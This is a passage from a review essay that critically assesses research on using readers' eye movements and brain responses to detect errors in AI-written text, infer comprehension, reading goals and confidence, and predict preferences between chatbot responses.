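Readers went back and reread when they noticed an error, but when they missed one, they read much as if it weren't there, and slightly faster on several measures. The clearest difference between missed errors and controls came before the critical word, where first fixations were shorter for missed errors (237 milliseconds against 265). This might mean that readers missed errors when they were reading less carefully, but Bohan doubts it, because the effect was small and an earlier experiment did not show the same pattern.

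Bohan's failure to find a reaction to missed errors is weaker evidence than a positive finding would be. Bohan calculated that the experiment had a good chance of detecting a reaction as large as the one to noticed errors, but it could easily have overlooked a smaller one. Regressions from the rest of the sentence were 6 percentage points more frequent for missed errors than for controls, with a standard error of 4.2 points, so the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere between about −3 and +15 points. Elsewhere in the thesis, Bohan reports some signs that readers process missed errors unconsciously, but calls them weak and in need of replication.

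A monitoring system would have no record of which errors the reader had noticed. When Bohan pooled noticed and missed errors and compared them with the controls, only the rate of regressions from the rest of the sentence still differed reliably. Readers made these regressions in 34% of passages with an error and 26% of those without.

### Readers who are not looking for errors

The warning may have made people read more suspiciously than usual. In another experiment, Bohan gave 21 students similar passages without mentioning errors, then showed them the errors and asked which they had noticed. They said they had noticed 39% of them. That figure is probably too high, because people tend to believe they noticed something once someone has pointed it out.

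Even when these students said they had noticed an error, their eye movements showed only a faint sign of it. Their first-pass reading time on the critical word was 350 milliseconds, compared with 293 in the controls. The difference was reliable when Bohan averaged by reader but not by passage, so it may not carry over to other errors. The students also did not show the rereading that had accompanied noticed errors in the earlier experiment. This may be partly because they misremembered which errors they had noticed, which would mix missed errors in with noticed ones.

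More blatant errors can disrupt reading even when readers haven't been warned about them. Bohan cites Braze and colleagues (2002), whose unwarned participants read sentences such as "The wall will surely bite after a few years" and made more and more regressions as they approached the end.

Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026), in *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, avoided both the warning and the reliance on later memory, though they studied grammatical errors rather than factual ones. Their 77 participants read sentences such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication", where "are" should be "is". Most sentences in the experiment were ordinary and were followed by a comprehension question. Each test sentence was followed by a question about whether anything had been wrong with it, and participants couldn't predict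 which question would come.

Readers rejected only 21.7% of the ungrammatical sentences, and 8.5% of the grammatical ones. When they noticed the mistake, they spent about 746 milliseconds longer on the whole sentence than when they missed it. When they missed it, their total reading time was the same as for a correct sentence, and the only sign of the error was a delay of about 20 milliseconds around the verb.

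Staub and colleagues found that the verb's higher surprisal in the ungrammatical version fully accounted for this small delay, so the delay need not reflect an unconscious reaction to the mistake. GPT-2 gave "are" a probability of 4.6% after "The editors of the magazines" and 0.3% after "The editor of the magazines", a difference of almost four bits of surprisal. When readers missed a mistake, a developer could therefore have computed the remaining effect on their gaze from the text.

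Whether readers noticed the errors also depended on the other sentences they saw. In a second experiment, Staub and colleagues added 20 sentences with more obvious agreement errors, and 69 new participants rejected 35.5% of the original test sentences. When the researchers gave 28 people from the first experiment a test sentence on paper and asked directly whether it was grammatical, 20 said it was not. A gaze recording of someone reading an AI answer for information may therefore show far fewer reactions to errors than a recording of the same person asked to check it.

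### Checking text against what the reader knows

Researchers use the term "validation" for comparing a text with what the reader already knows. Tobias Richter, Murray Singer and Edward O'Brien have each argued that readers do this routinely as part of understanding the text, without separately deciding to check it. In experiments that Richter and colleagues published in 2009, people read sentences one word at a time and sometimes had to say whether a word was spelled correctly. They took longer to say yes if the word made the sentence false, although truth was irrelevant to the task. The effect depended on firm knowledge of the subject.

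A model by O'Brien and Anne Cook explains why such effects often come late. Words first activate related memories. The reader then connects these memories to the text so far, and finally checks whether the connections hold. The stages overlap, so a reader who is satisfied with the connections may move on before finishing the check. This also fits the Moses illusion, because Moses and the Ark are so closely related in memory that the connection seems good enough.

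Validation requires the reader to know the relevant fact. Bohan describes an experiment by Hagoort and colleagues (2004) that used the sentence "Dutch trains are white". Dutch trains are yellow, and the word "white" produced a larger N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and grows when the word is hard to fit into its context. The sentence is fluent and sensible, so a reader who didn't know the trains' color would have no reason to react to it.

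Suppose an AI answer states that the Suez Canal opened in 1859. Work began that year, but the canal opened in 1869. The false date has as many digits as the true one and fits the period equally well.

One reader is 90% sure of 1869 and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other 99 years from 1800 to 1899. Another knows only that the canal opened at some point in those hundred years and considers all of them equally likely. Taking surprisal from each reader's own beliefs gives:

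| Reader | Surprisal of "1869" | Surprisal of "1859" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the date | 0.15 bits | 9.95 bits | 9.8 bits |
| Knows only the century | 6.64 bits | 6.64 bits | 0 bits |

At 12.4 milliseconds per bit, the optimistic upper figure from Timkey and colleagues, the reader who knows the date would spend about 120 milliseconds longer on the false date than on the true one, while the reader who knows only the century would treat both alike. The second reader's gaze record would be equally likely whether the date was true or false, so someone who thought that one date in ten was wrong should still think so after seeing it. A more accurate tracker would not change this, nor would more readers with the same gap in their knowledge.

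Gaze can at most reveal that a statement conflicts with what the reader believes. A reader who doesn't know a date may look at the correct one for longer than an informed reader does, because it is new to them. And a reader who wrongly remembers the date as 1859 would be more surprised by the correct date than by the false one.

Real readers differ in what they know. Suppose that 20% of readers know when the canal opened and that half of them notice the error, about the same rate as Bohan's forewarned students. Then only 10% of readings contain a reaction. If regressions occur in 42% of those readings and 21% of the others, as in Bohan's experiment, the overall rate is 23.1%, compared with 21% for a true date.

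A language model that has learned the date will also assign a high surprisal to "1859", so a developer can use surprisal to flag the error without any reader. Gaze adds more information when the model assigns a high probability to a false statement and the reader knows it is false.

### True and false headlines

In *Factuality Checking in News Headlines with Eye Tracking*, Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2020) took 108 headlines from a Danish news site and falsified 36 by reversing part of their meaning. For example, a city "among most expensive cities to relocate to" became one of the least expensive. Fifty-five people, aged 19 to 33, saw three headlines at a time and picked the most recent, without knowing that one of the three was always false.

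The participants spent less time looking at false headlines than at true ones, by 0.15 standard deviations for total gaze duration and 0.11 for total fixation duration. They made fewer fixations on the false headlines, but neither the first fixation nor the average fixation was reliably shorter. A headline's position on the screen had a larger effect than whether it was true. Putting it at the bottom instead of the top reduced total fixation duration by 0.24 standard deviations.

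The inflated carrots had the opposite effect, making people look longer. The difference in task may explain this. Someone trying to find the most recent headline may quickly rule out one that matches no event they remember, whereas someone trying to understand a sentence has to deal with the part that doesn't fit. A system that learned from people reading for comprehension that long looks indicate an error could therefore draw the wrong conclusion when people are searching headlines.

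Hansen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on gaze duration, fixation duration, and each headline's length and position. When its predictions were averaged over 28 people, it reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.688 on headlines not used in training. With only 36 false headlines, that figure is uncertain by roughly 0.11 in either direction, but still above chance. For a single reader, a difference as small as the one they measured corresponds to an area of only about 0.55.

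The gaze classifier was 63.4% accurate. Two thirds of the headlines were true, so a program that called every headline true would have scored 66.7% but caught no false ones. The classifier caught 66% of the false headlines and wrongly flagged 38% of the true ones.

The experiment has no text-only baseline for these headlines. Hansen and colleagues cite text classifiers with accuracies between 39% and 86%, but those worked on other material. The researchers produced all the false headlines with a short list of substitutions, such as "least" for "most", "worst" for "best" and "admits" for "denies", while the true ones kept a journalist's wording. They checked that the true and false headlines had similar proportions of content words and tried to make the edited ones sound natural, but a program that looked for words like "least" and "worst" might still have performed as well as the gaze classifier,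 and readers may have responded to slightly odd phrasing instead of falsehood.

### Searching a passage for unsupported claims

An AI system hallucinates when it produces a fluent statement that is false or has no support in its source. In *Eyes Show the Way*, Maharaj, Saxena and colleagues (2023) recorded the gaze of five people aged 21 to 25 as they looked for such statements. Each of the 500 items paired a claim of about 13 words with a passage of about 92. Participants pressed one key if the passage supported the claim and another if it did not. The items came from FactCC, a dataset whose creators had altered sentences from news articles, for example by swapping names or adding a negation.

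The participants were looking for errors from the start, and the instructions told them to treat the task as searching and matching. They read the claim, scanned the passage for a similar sentence, and compared the two in detail. On average, 78% of their fixation was on one or two sentences of the passage, and they never looked at most of its words. The recordings therefore show where people look for evidence when verifying a claim, but not whether someone reading an answer for information would have become suspicious.

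Agreement between the participants was only moderately high, even though the evidence was on the screen. Cohen's kappa was 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Maharaj and colleagues then built a detector on BERT, a small language model from 2018. The detector first selects the sentence in the passage most similar to the claim. A second component predicts how long people would look at each word, and the detector gives more weight to words that people are predicted to look at longer. The researchers trained this component on their own gaze recordings and on two collections of gaze recordings from ordinary reading.

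The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims, for which guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT with sentence selection | 69.5% |
| The same, with word weighting but no gaze data | 86.4% |
| The same, with word weighting trained on gaze data | 87.1% |
| ChatGPT, reasoning step by step | 79.5% |
| SummaC-Conv, a text-only detector | 89.5% |

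Almost all of the improvement came from adding the word-weighting component, which works nearly as well without gaze data. The gaze data added 0.7 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test set had only 62 unsupported claims, so classifying one more of them correctly raises balanced accuracy by 0.8 points.

The best text-only detector scored higher than the gaze-trained one. Maharaj and colleagues note that their detector was right in 92% of the cases that SummaC-Conv got wrong. But a comparison restricted to one detector's mistakes will favour the other, and it leaves out the cases where SummaC-Conv was right and theirs was wrong. The detectors also date from 2023, and language models have improved a lot since then, so the gaze-trained detector's gain of less than a point over BERT is even less relevant to a developer today.

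### Brain responses to AI hallucinations

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, distinguished errors that readers noticed from errors they missed in AI-written text. They recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG), not eye movements. Twenty-seven people looked at a picture for six seconds, then read a one-sentence description of it, one word at a time, at 750 milliseconds per word. Half of the 120 descriptions contained an error, such as an object that was not in the picture or a wrong number of objects. After each description, participants said whether it matched the picture.

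This design removes two of the difficulties discussed above. Participants had just seen the picture, so they all knew enough to spot the error, and they were all checking. They answered correctly 84% of the time. But the fixed pace made rereading impossible, so the experiment can't show how the same errors would have affected regressions.

Words that participants recognised as wrong produced stronger responses than correct words, beginning within about 100 milliseconds and continuing beyond 550. Zhu and colleagues attribute the early differences to attention and the later ones to re-evaluating the sentence. Responses to errors that participants missed did not differ significantly from responses to correct words at any stage. But with 27 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only effects with a Cohen's d of about 0.46 or more.

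The researchers also trained classifiers on the brain signals. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for single words, from the best of three classifiers in each comparison.

| Comparison | Trained and tested on the same person | Tested on a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed errors and correct words | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Missed errors and correct words | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Noticed errors and missed errors | 0.55 | 0.54 |

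The top row shows how strong a signal can be when people check for errors and find them, though the task probably strengthened it. Participants were waiting for a mismatch, and Zhu and colleagues note that words relevant to a reader's task also produced larger brain responses in earlier experiments. The participants also reported these errors themselves a moment later by pressing a key.

The other two rows are hard to reconcile with the first. If the brain responded to missed errors as it does to correct words, a classifier should be able to tell noticed errors from missed ones almost as easily as it tells noticed errors from correct words. It couldn't, probably because each participant missed only about seven errors, too few to train a classifier well. The chance-level scores for missed errors therefore don't prove that the brain failed to register them.

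The averaged responses leave the same question open. Around 400 milliseconds after the word, when the brain is fitting its meaning into the context, responses to noticed and missed errors did not differ significantly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may have subconsciously registered a conflict even when they gave the wrong answer. But responses to missed errors and correct words did not differ significantly either. The response to missed errors may have fallen between the other two, but the experiment was too small to tell.

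## Inferring comprehension, goals and confidence from gaze

An average over many readers can show a difference that is invisible in any single recording. But a system that used gaze to supervise a language model would have to work from single recordings, because usually only one person reads a given answer. In this task, which researchers call decoding, a classifier receives one reader's eye movements over one passage, often with the passage itself, and predicts something about that reader. Its accuracy ranges from about 90% to barely better than guessing, depending on what it predicts.

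### What counts as a fair test

Much of this work uses OneStop, a collection of laboratory recordings of 360 adult native English speakers reading Guardian articles. Each person read 54 paragraphs, which average 109 words. After each paragraph they answered a multiple-choice question on a new screen and could not go back to the text. Half of the participants saw the question before the paragraph, so they read to find the answer, while the other half saw it only afterwards.

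A classifier can score well on such data for the wrong reasons. It may recognise the habits of a reader who was in its training data, or it may have learned from other data on the same passage that most people get the question wrong. Researchers therefore test classifiers on new readers, on new texts, and on both at once.

Accuracy can be much lower on new readers than on new texts. In *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements*, Shubi, Hadar and Berzak (2024) trained classifiers to tell OneStop's two groups apart. One that used only eye movements was 71.5% accurate on new texts read by familiar readers, but 61.0% accurate on new readers. Each participant stayed in the same group throughout, so a classifier could infer a familiar reader's group by recognising the reader. For AI-generated text, the results on new texts matter most, since an assistant writes a new answer to almost every question.

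Classifiers also need to beat simple baselines. One is reading speed, which *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) uses as the main comparison because measuring it requires no eye tracker. Another is a classifier that receives the text but no eye movements. It can learn that some questions are harder than others, which helps it predict a reader's answer without any information about the reader.

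### Reading goals

In the study of reading goals, the best single classifier was 90.3% accurate at identifying whether someone was looking for an answer. People who know the question tend to read faster, but reading time alone gave only 59.0% accuracy. The classifier was still 88.2% accurate when both the reader and the text were new to it.

This classifier is built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and receives a description of every fixation in order. Its accuracy depends on both the text and the order of the fixations. The best classifier without the text reached 67.3%, and a version of the RoBERTa classifier that received totals for each word instead of individual fixations reached 63.5%. Much of the information is available early, as the classifier was 77.6% accurate using only the first 5% of fixations, or about a second and a half of reading.

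It is harder to work out what the reader is looking for. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (Hadar, Shubi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether classifiers could identify which of three possible questions about a paragraph the reader had seen. The best classifier was right 49.3% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Two of the three questions concerned the same part of the paragraph, and the classifier chose correctly between those two 57.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

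Hadar and colleagues tried a simpler method of identifying the question, which compared the question's meaning with the words that the reader had looked at longest. It failed, with two versions scoring 33.4% and 34.2%. People do look longer on average at what interests them, but one person's reading times over one paragraph are too noisy for this method to work. The successful classifier did better with readers who spent more time on the relevant part and less on the rest.

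The researchers also had language models write out the reader's question from a list of fixations. On new texts, models with gaze data mostly did better than models without it. However, a different human-written question about the same part of the paragraph was closer to the true question in wording and meaning than anything the models produced.

Goals may be relatively easy to decode because a reader has the goal before the first fixation, and it influences where they look throughout the paragraph. A goal decoder could help interpret other gaze data, because people notice more errors when they are checking for them. Gaze that shows no disruption is therefore better evidence of a sound text if the reader was checking it. But these classifiers distinguish looking for an answer from reading for general understanding, and neither group in OneStop was looking for errors.

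### Repeated reading

OneStop participants who did not see the questions in advance read two of their ten articles twice. Meiri, Shubi and colleagues (*Déjà Vu?*, 2025) used their gaze recordings to test whether a classifier could distinguish a first reading from a second.

| Task | Guessing | Reading speed | Best classifier with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this recording a first or a second reading? | 50% | 66.6% | 70.2% |
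| Which of one person's two recordings came first? | 50% | 87.7% | 91.4% |

In both tasks, eye tracking improved on reading time alone by a little under four percentage points. A second recording of the same person reading the same text added about 21 points.

Part of that improvement comes from having two measurements. If reading speeds follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 66.6% on single recordings implies about 73% on pairs from different readers. The remaining 15 points come from comparing people with themselves on the same text, which cancels out differences between fast and slow readers and between easy and hard paragraphs. Comparing how one person reads two AI responses to the same prompt cancels only the differences between readers, because the responses are different texts.

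Meiri and colleagues also tried using simulated gaze in place of the missing recording of the same person. They generated a typical first reading of each paragraph with E-Z Reader, a program that simulates eye movements. Adding it to the input changed the best classifier's accuracy from 69.6% to 70.2%, which is not a significant difference.

The best classifier seems to have relied heavily on reading speed. Participants read faster as the session went on, and the classifier increasingly mistook their first readings for second ones. When the researchers accounted for speed, this trend was no longer significant.

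### Comprehension

A reader's comprehension of a passage is closer to what an overseer needs to know, but it is much harder to decode from gaze. In *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*, Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024) tried to predict whether OneStop's participants would answer each question correctly. The table shows balanced accuracy for participants who had not seen the question in advance. The last row gives the best result from six classifiers in each column, which slightly overstates their performance.

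| Input | New texts | New readers | New texts and new readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Text only | 54.8% | 63.1% | 55.2% |
| Summary measures of gaze only | 53.3% | 50.8% | 53.8% |
| Gaze and text, best result | 55.5% | 64.1% | 57.1% |

Most of the success in predicting new readers' answers comes from the text. A classifier that has learned how other people answered a question can predict the next person's answer fairly well without gaze data, and adding gaze improves the result by one percentage point. The study compared each of its four new classifiers with the text-only baseline in eight settings. Two of the 32 comparisons showed a significant gain, which is close to what chance alone could produce.

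Evidence about the individual reader was clearer when the classifier had to predict which of the four answers the person would choose. On new texts, the text-only baseline scored 25.3%, about the same as guessing, and the best classifier with gaze scored 29.4%. Of the three wrong answers, one reflected a misreading of the relevant passage, one drew on another part of the paragraph, and one had no support in the paragraph. Gaze may therefore contain a little information about what a reader took from the text.

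These accuracies are too low to identify individual misunderstandings. Participants who had not seen the question beforehand answered 81.2% of questions correctly. A decoder with a balanced accuracy of 59% might catch 59% of misunderstandings and wrongly flag 41% of successful readings. Out of 1,000 readings, it would flag 111 of the 188 that led to a wrong answer and 333 of the 812 that led to a right one. Only a quarter of its warnings would be correct, compared with 19% if it flagged readings at random.

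Shubi and colleagues leave open whether eye movements contain too little information or the classifiers fail to extract it. Wrong answers were also scarce in the training data.

Later research has benefited from shared tests. *EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025) combines six existing datasets into a benchmark with about 1,500 participants and 31,000 readings in total. Each of its seven tasks involves making a prediction from one person's reading of one passage.

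| What the classifier predicts | Dataset (number of readers) |
|---|---|
| Whether the reader answers a comprehension question correctly | OneStop (180), SB-SAT (95), PoTeC (75) |
| How difficult the reader finds the text | SB-SAT (95) |
| Whether the reader is an expert in the subject | PoTeC (75) |
| Whether the reader judges a claim correctly | IITB-HGC (5) |
| The reader's general comprehension skill | CopCo (57) |
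| The reader's vocabulary | MECO L2 (1,098) |
| Whether the reader has dyslexia | CopCo (57) |

The claim-judging task is the closest to oversight, but it has the least data. It uses recordings by Maharaj and colleagues of five people searching passages for evidence, so any result for new readers depends on how those five happened to behave. The classifier must predict whether the reader's verdict was right, not whether the claim was true.

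To compare classifiers across tasks, EyeBench converts their results to a common scale and averages them. A text-only version of RoBERTa scores 0.672, and the best version that adds gaze scores 0.757. A conventional machine-learning method without a language model scores highest, at 0.788. Several neural networks that use gaze score below the text-only baseline. The average covers traits such as dyslexia and vocabulary as well as reactions to a particular text, so a high score doesn't show that a classifier can detect misunderstanding.

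Newer results on inferring comprehension alone remain weak. *LEXIC* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier small enough to run on a reader's own device. It uses the duration and position of each fixation, pupil size, and the length and frequency of the fixated word. On OneStop, it reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.529 for new texts (Cohen's d of about 0.10) and 0.554 for new readers (about 0.19). When both the reader and the text were new, it scored 0.520, which is indistinguishable from chance because the result varied so much between test sets.

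LEXIC did better than an earlier neural network that used only gaze, which scored 0.496 on both new texts and new readers. But Lee and colleagues did not compare it with a text-only classifier. Adding word length and frequency raised LEXIC's score by about three points on new readers, whose passages were in its training data, but by only one point on new texts, so these features may have helped it recognise difficult passages. EyeBench's larger classifiers, which contain language models, score between 0.56 and 0.63 on the same dataset for the three kinds of test combined.

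### Confidence and effort with AI advice

OneStop's participants read newspaper articles without help. Having an AI system's answer may change how a person reads, and *Eyes Can’t Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Its 54 participants judged whether claims were true, and each claim came with supporting evidence. The claims were adapted from a dataset of questions that require several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

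Each participant judged twelve claims: four without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice. The researchers created the incorrect advice by reversing the recommendation, and kept its length and format similar to the correct advice. After each decision, participants rated their confidence and mental effort on seven-point scales.

| Average | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
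|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (1–7) | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |

Advice made participants more confident whether it was right or wrong, and the small difference in confidence between the two cases was not significant. Advice did not significantly change how often participants were right. They could check the evidence themselves, and their answers to a separate question showed that they generally recognised which advice was wrong.

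An eye tracker recorded participants' gaze 60 times a second. For each region of the screen (the claim and evidence, the advice, and the rating scales), Sun and colleagues computed the number and duration of fixations, the number and length of saccades, the time before the first fixation, and pupil diameter, which tends to increase with effort.

Participants looked at the evidence most when they had no advice. They made fewer fixations and saccades there when the advice was correct. They examined the evidence more when the advice was incorrect than when it was correct, and took longest to turn to the rating scales. Average gaze therefore differed between correct and incorrect advice, in a setting where people could catch incorrect advice and generally did. Sun and colleagues did not test whether a classifier could use this difference to identify incorrect advice.

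They trained seven kinds of classifier to predict whether a participant's confidence and effort were high or low, and whether the decision was correct. Each test used a person who was not in the training data. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for one of the better kinds, which averages many decision trees. The last column shows results for the same method without gaze data, using only a questionnaire about the participant's background, experience with AI and trust in technology.

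| Predicted | Gaze, all trials | Gaze, no advice | Gaze, correct advice | Gaze, incorrect advice | Questionnaire, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| High mental effort | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Correct decision | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that gaze is best at predicting whether a decision is correct, because most of their classifiers predicted this with about 79% accuracy. But participants made the correct decision 79% of the time, so a program that always predicted "correct" would do equally well. One classifier with 79% accuracy had an area under the ROC curve of 0.49, no better than chance.

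Gaze provided some information about confidence and effort, but the questionnaire predicted effort equally well and confidence nearly as well. The two sources were partly complementary. A neural network predicting effort reached an area under the curve of 0.62 with gaze alone, 0.67 with the questionnaire alone and 0.76 with both. The gaze figures may be too optimistic for practical use because they include eye movements over the scales on which participants entered their ratings. Those movements were among the most useful for predicting confidence, and ordinary AI answers don't come with these scales.

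The link between gaze and mental effort appears weaker when people have advice, with an area under the curve of 0.57 or 0.61 instead of 0.68. Fixations, saccades and pupil size were the best predictors of effort when the advice was correct, but a participant's previous experience with AI became much more important when the advice was incorrect. For predicting correct decisions, gaze on the advice mattered more when the advice was correct, and gaze on the evidence mattered more when the advice was wrong.

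These differences are suggestive at most. Each condition had no more than 216 decisions, so an area near 0.6 is uncertain by at least 0.07 in either direction. The classifiers for single conditions also had only a third of the training data. People made the wrong decision after receiving incorrect advice in only about 39 cases, and these cases matter most for oversight.

If the link does change, a decoder trained under one condition could make errors under another. Suppose people without advice look at the evidence more when they are unsure, and a decoder learns this rule. People with incorrect advice also look at the evidence more than people with correct advice, so the decoder would infer that they are less confident, although participants reported nearly the same confidence in both conditions. People with correct advice might look at the evidence less because they also have advice to read,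 and the decoder would count this as confidence. Sun and colleagues did not train a decoder in one condition and test it in another, so the size of such errors is unknown.

They recommend telling the decoder which condition applies, and they tested a system that sent each trial to a classifier trained for its condition. With the tree-based method, the system reached an area of 0.65 for confidence and 0.63 for effort, slightly worse than a single classifier trained on all trials. The system also couldn't be used for oversight, because choosing between the classifiers for correct and incorrect advice requires knowing whether the AI is right.

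## Gaze and preferences between AI responses

Reward models learn from preference pairs, so gaze would be most useful to a developer if it showed which of two responses a reader prefers. Since 2025, researchers have published three eye-tracking datasets for this purpose. All three link gaze to preference only weakly, and their results conflict on whether a long look is a good or bad sign.

### Forerunners in translation and text quality

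Researchers first tried the idea on machine translation. *Eyes Don't Lie* (Sajjad, Guzmán and colleagues, 2016) used 60 sentences, each with the machine translations that earlier judges had considered best and worst. Six evaluators compared every translation with a correct reference and scored it from 0 to 100 while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers expected bad translations to take longer to read and to cause more regressions.

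They reported the share of pairs that a method ordered correctly minus the share it ordered incorrectly, which can be converted into preference accuracy. The best combination of eye-jump features picked the translation that the evaluator preferred in about 64% of pairs. BLEU, a standard score based on the words and phrases a translation shares with the reference, reached 67% without gaze data. Combining BLEU with gaze raised accuracy to 71%. Two evaluators agreed with each other in 67% of pairs on average. The program was tested on new sentences, but with the same evaluators it was trained on.

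In *Eyes are the Windows to the Soul* (Mathias, Kanojia and colleagues, 2018), 20 people read 30 texts of about 200 words each and rated their organisation, coherence and cohesion. The researchers had made some of the texts worse by cutting sentences and paragraphs. Fixations and regressions were longest on the lowest-rated texts. Agreement between predicted quality ratings and the readers' own was 0.23 using text features, 0.30 using gaze and 0.55 using both, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

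The large gain from combining them may be partly an artefact. The paper doesn't mention grouping the readings by reader or text before splitting them into training and test data, so the neural network may have recognised individual readers. The results also look unstable. Gaze alone scored 0.62 on readings where the reader answered both comprehension questions correctly and 0.48 on those with one correct answer. These two groups make up 530 of the 600 readings, yet the score on all 600 was 0.30.

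Both studies used obviously flawed texts, which are hard to read. But two chatbot responses may be equally easy to read, and a person may still prefer one because it is more complete or more interesting.

### OASST-ETC: reading one response after the other

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a 60 Hz eye tracker to record the gaze of 24 people as they compared pairs of responses to prompts from a pool of 360. The responses came from OpenAssistant Conversations, a collection in which volunteers wrote and ranked replies in the style of a chatbot. The paper describes the responses as LLM-generated in its summary but describes the collection as human-generated. For each prompt, the researchers chose the two replies that the volunteers had ranked furthest apart.

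Participants read the prompt, then one response, then the other, and chose between them. Each judged 30 of the 45 prompts and could skip subjects they knew too little about. The table shows Cohen's d for the difference in each reading measure between preferred and rejected responses. A negative value means the measure was lower for the preferred response. For the last column, a model predicted the measures from the text alone.

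| Measure, averaged over words | Recorded gaze, 326 pairs | Recorded gaze, 107 pairs | Predicted gaze, 322 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| First fixation duration | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Number of fixations | −0.17 | −0.25 | −0.06 |

Readers thus spent longer per word on the rejected responses. Here $d$ is the average difference within a pair, divided by the standard deviation of those differences, which is the same as the test statistic $t$ divided by the square root of the number of pairs:

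$$d = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{-3.76}{\sqrt{326}} \approx -0.21$$

The paper reports a $d$ of −0.20. If the differences follow a bell curve, this means that the rejected response had the longer reading time per word in about 58% of pairs; a $d$ of −0.26 means about 60%. With a $d$ of −0.20, a program that always chose the response with the shorter time per word would therefore have a preference accuracy of about 58%.

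The paper calls the 107 pairs "unanimous", which suggests that the readers agreed about them, but some of its figure captions describe them as the pairs that three participants read. The number fits that description. If each of the three people assigned to a prompt skipped a third of their prompts at random, all three would read 8/27 of the 360, or about 107. Averaging three recordings removes some noise, so the larger effect in these pairs doesn't show that the gaze signal is clearer when readers agree.

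The preferred responses were also longer, with a $d$ of 3.37 for word count, calculated from each participant's average over about 30 pairs. For single pairs, $d$ should then be at least 3.37/√30, or about 0.62, which would make the preferred response longer in roughly 73% of pairs. Always picking the longer response would do about 15 percentage points better than the gaze rule. Preferred responses also contained longer words, which normally take more time to read, so word length can't explain why people read these responses faster.

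The preference labels came from the volunteers who built the original collection, not from the people whose eyes Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tracked. The researchers kept these labels because anyone training a model on this data would use them. Their own participants chose the same response as the volunteers in only 58% of trials, so the table shows how participants read the responses that the volunteers preferred, not necessarily those they preferred themselves.

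If gaze depended only on the reader's own choice, sorting the data by the volunteers' labels would leave only 16% of the effect, because the reader's choice agrees with the label in 58% of trials and contradicts it in 42%. To leave a $d$ of 0.20, the effect of the reader's own choice would have to be about 1.25, which is implausible for such a noisy measure. At least part of the difference therefore probably comes from the texts. The predicted gaze also supports this, because readers' preferences could not influence it. It reproduced more than half of the effect on total reading time and all of the effect on first fixation duration.

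### GREAT: thirty-eight readers and thirty-nine texts

In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) also showed responses one after the other. Their dataset, GREAT, uses 39 chatbot answers from a public collection with human preference labels. The answers average 65 words, fit on one screen and contain no mathematics or code. They came from 2023 models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several small open models.

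Thirty-eight non-native English speakers, all students on degree courses taught in English, each read 15 pairs of texts while a 60 Hz tracker recorded their gaze. After reading each pair, the students saw both texts together and rated their preference on a five-point scale. The researchers discarded 83 pairs because of unusual reading times, missing gaze data or late ratings, which left 487. The students' preferences matched the original labels 80% of the time, much more often than in OASST-ETC.

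The analysis uses three features of gaze:

- **Fixation time** is the total time on a text minus the time spent in saccades. It averaged 18.6 seconds.
- **Pixel dwelling time** is the average time per pixel, which the researchers treat as a measure of slow reading. It averaged 1.9 milliseconds.
- **Backward saccade frequency** is the number of regressions. It averaged 48.

The last figure is suspiciously high. Readers made an average of 109 saccades per text in all, so 44% of them went backwards, compared with 10 to 15% in skilled reading. Reading in a second language may explain some of this, but measurement error probably contributes. The tracker samples every 17 milliseconds, and the researchers averaged over five samples at a time, a window of 83 milliseconds, which is longer than the 30 milliseconds or so that a typical saccade lasts.

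He and colleagues first used these features to predict the original labels. Higher-rated texts had longer pixel dwelling times and more backward saccades, but shorter total fixation times. They present the longer pixel dwelling times as support for their first hypothesis, even though that hypothesis was that people would read better texts faster.

If the pixels measure the extent of the text, readers can spend more time per pixel but less time in total only when the text is shorter. Length may therefore explain both results, and the study has no baseline that uses length alone. Its text-only baseline sums the surprisal of every word under a language model, and this sum also tends to grow with length. In cross-validation, the sum explained 9.2% of the variation in ratings, gaze explained 8.2%, and the two together explained 12.5%.

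The statistical tests also overstate the evidence for these relationships. Each text's original label is the same for every reader. The analysis allows for differences between readers and between the models that wrote the texts, but otherwise treats nearly a thousand readings as independent evidence. There were only 39 texts, and a chance link between the quality of a few of them and another property, such as layout, would recur every time those texts were read.

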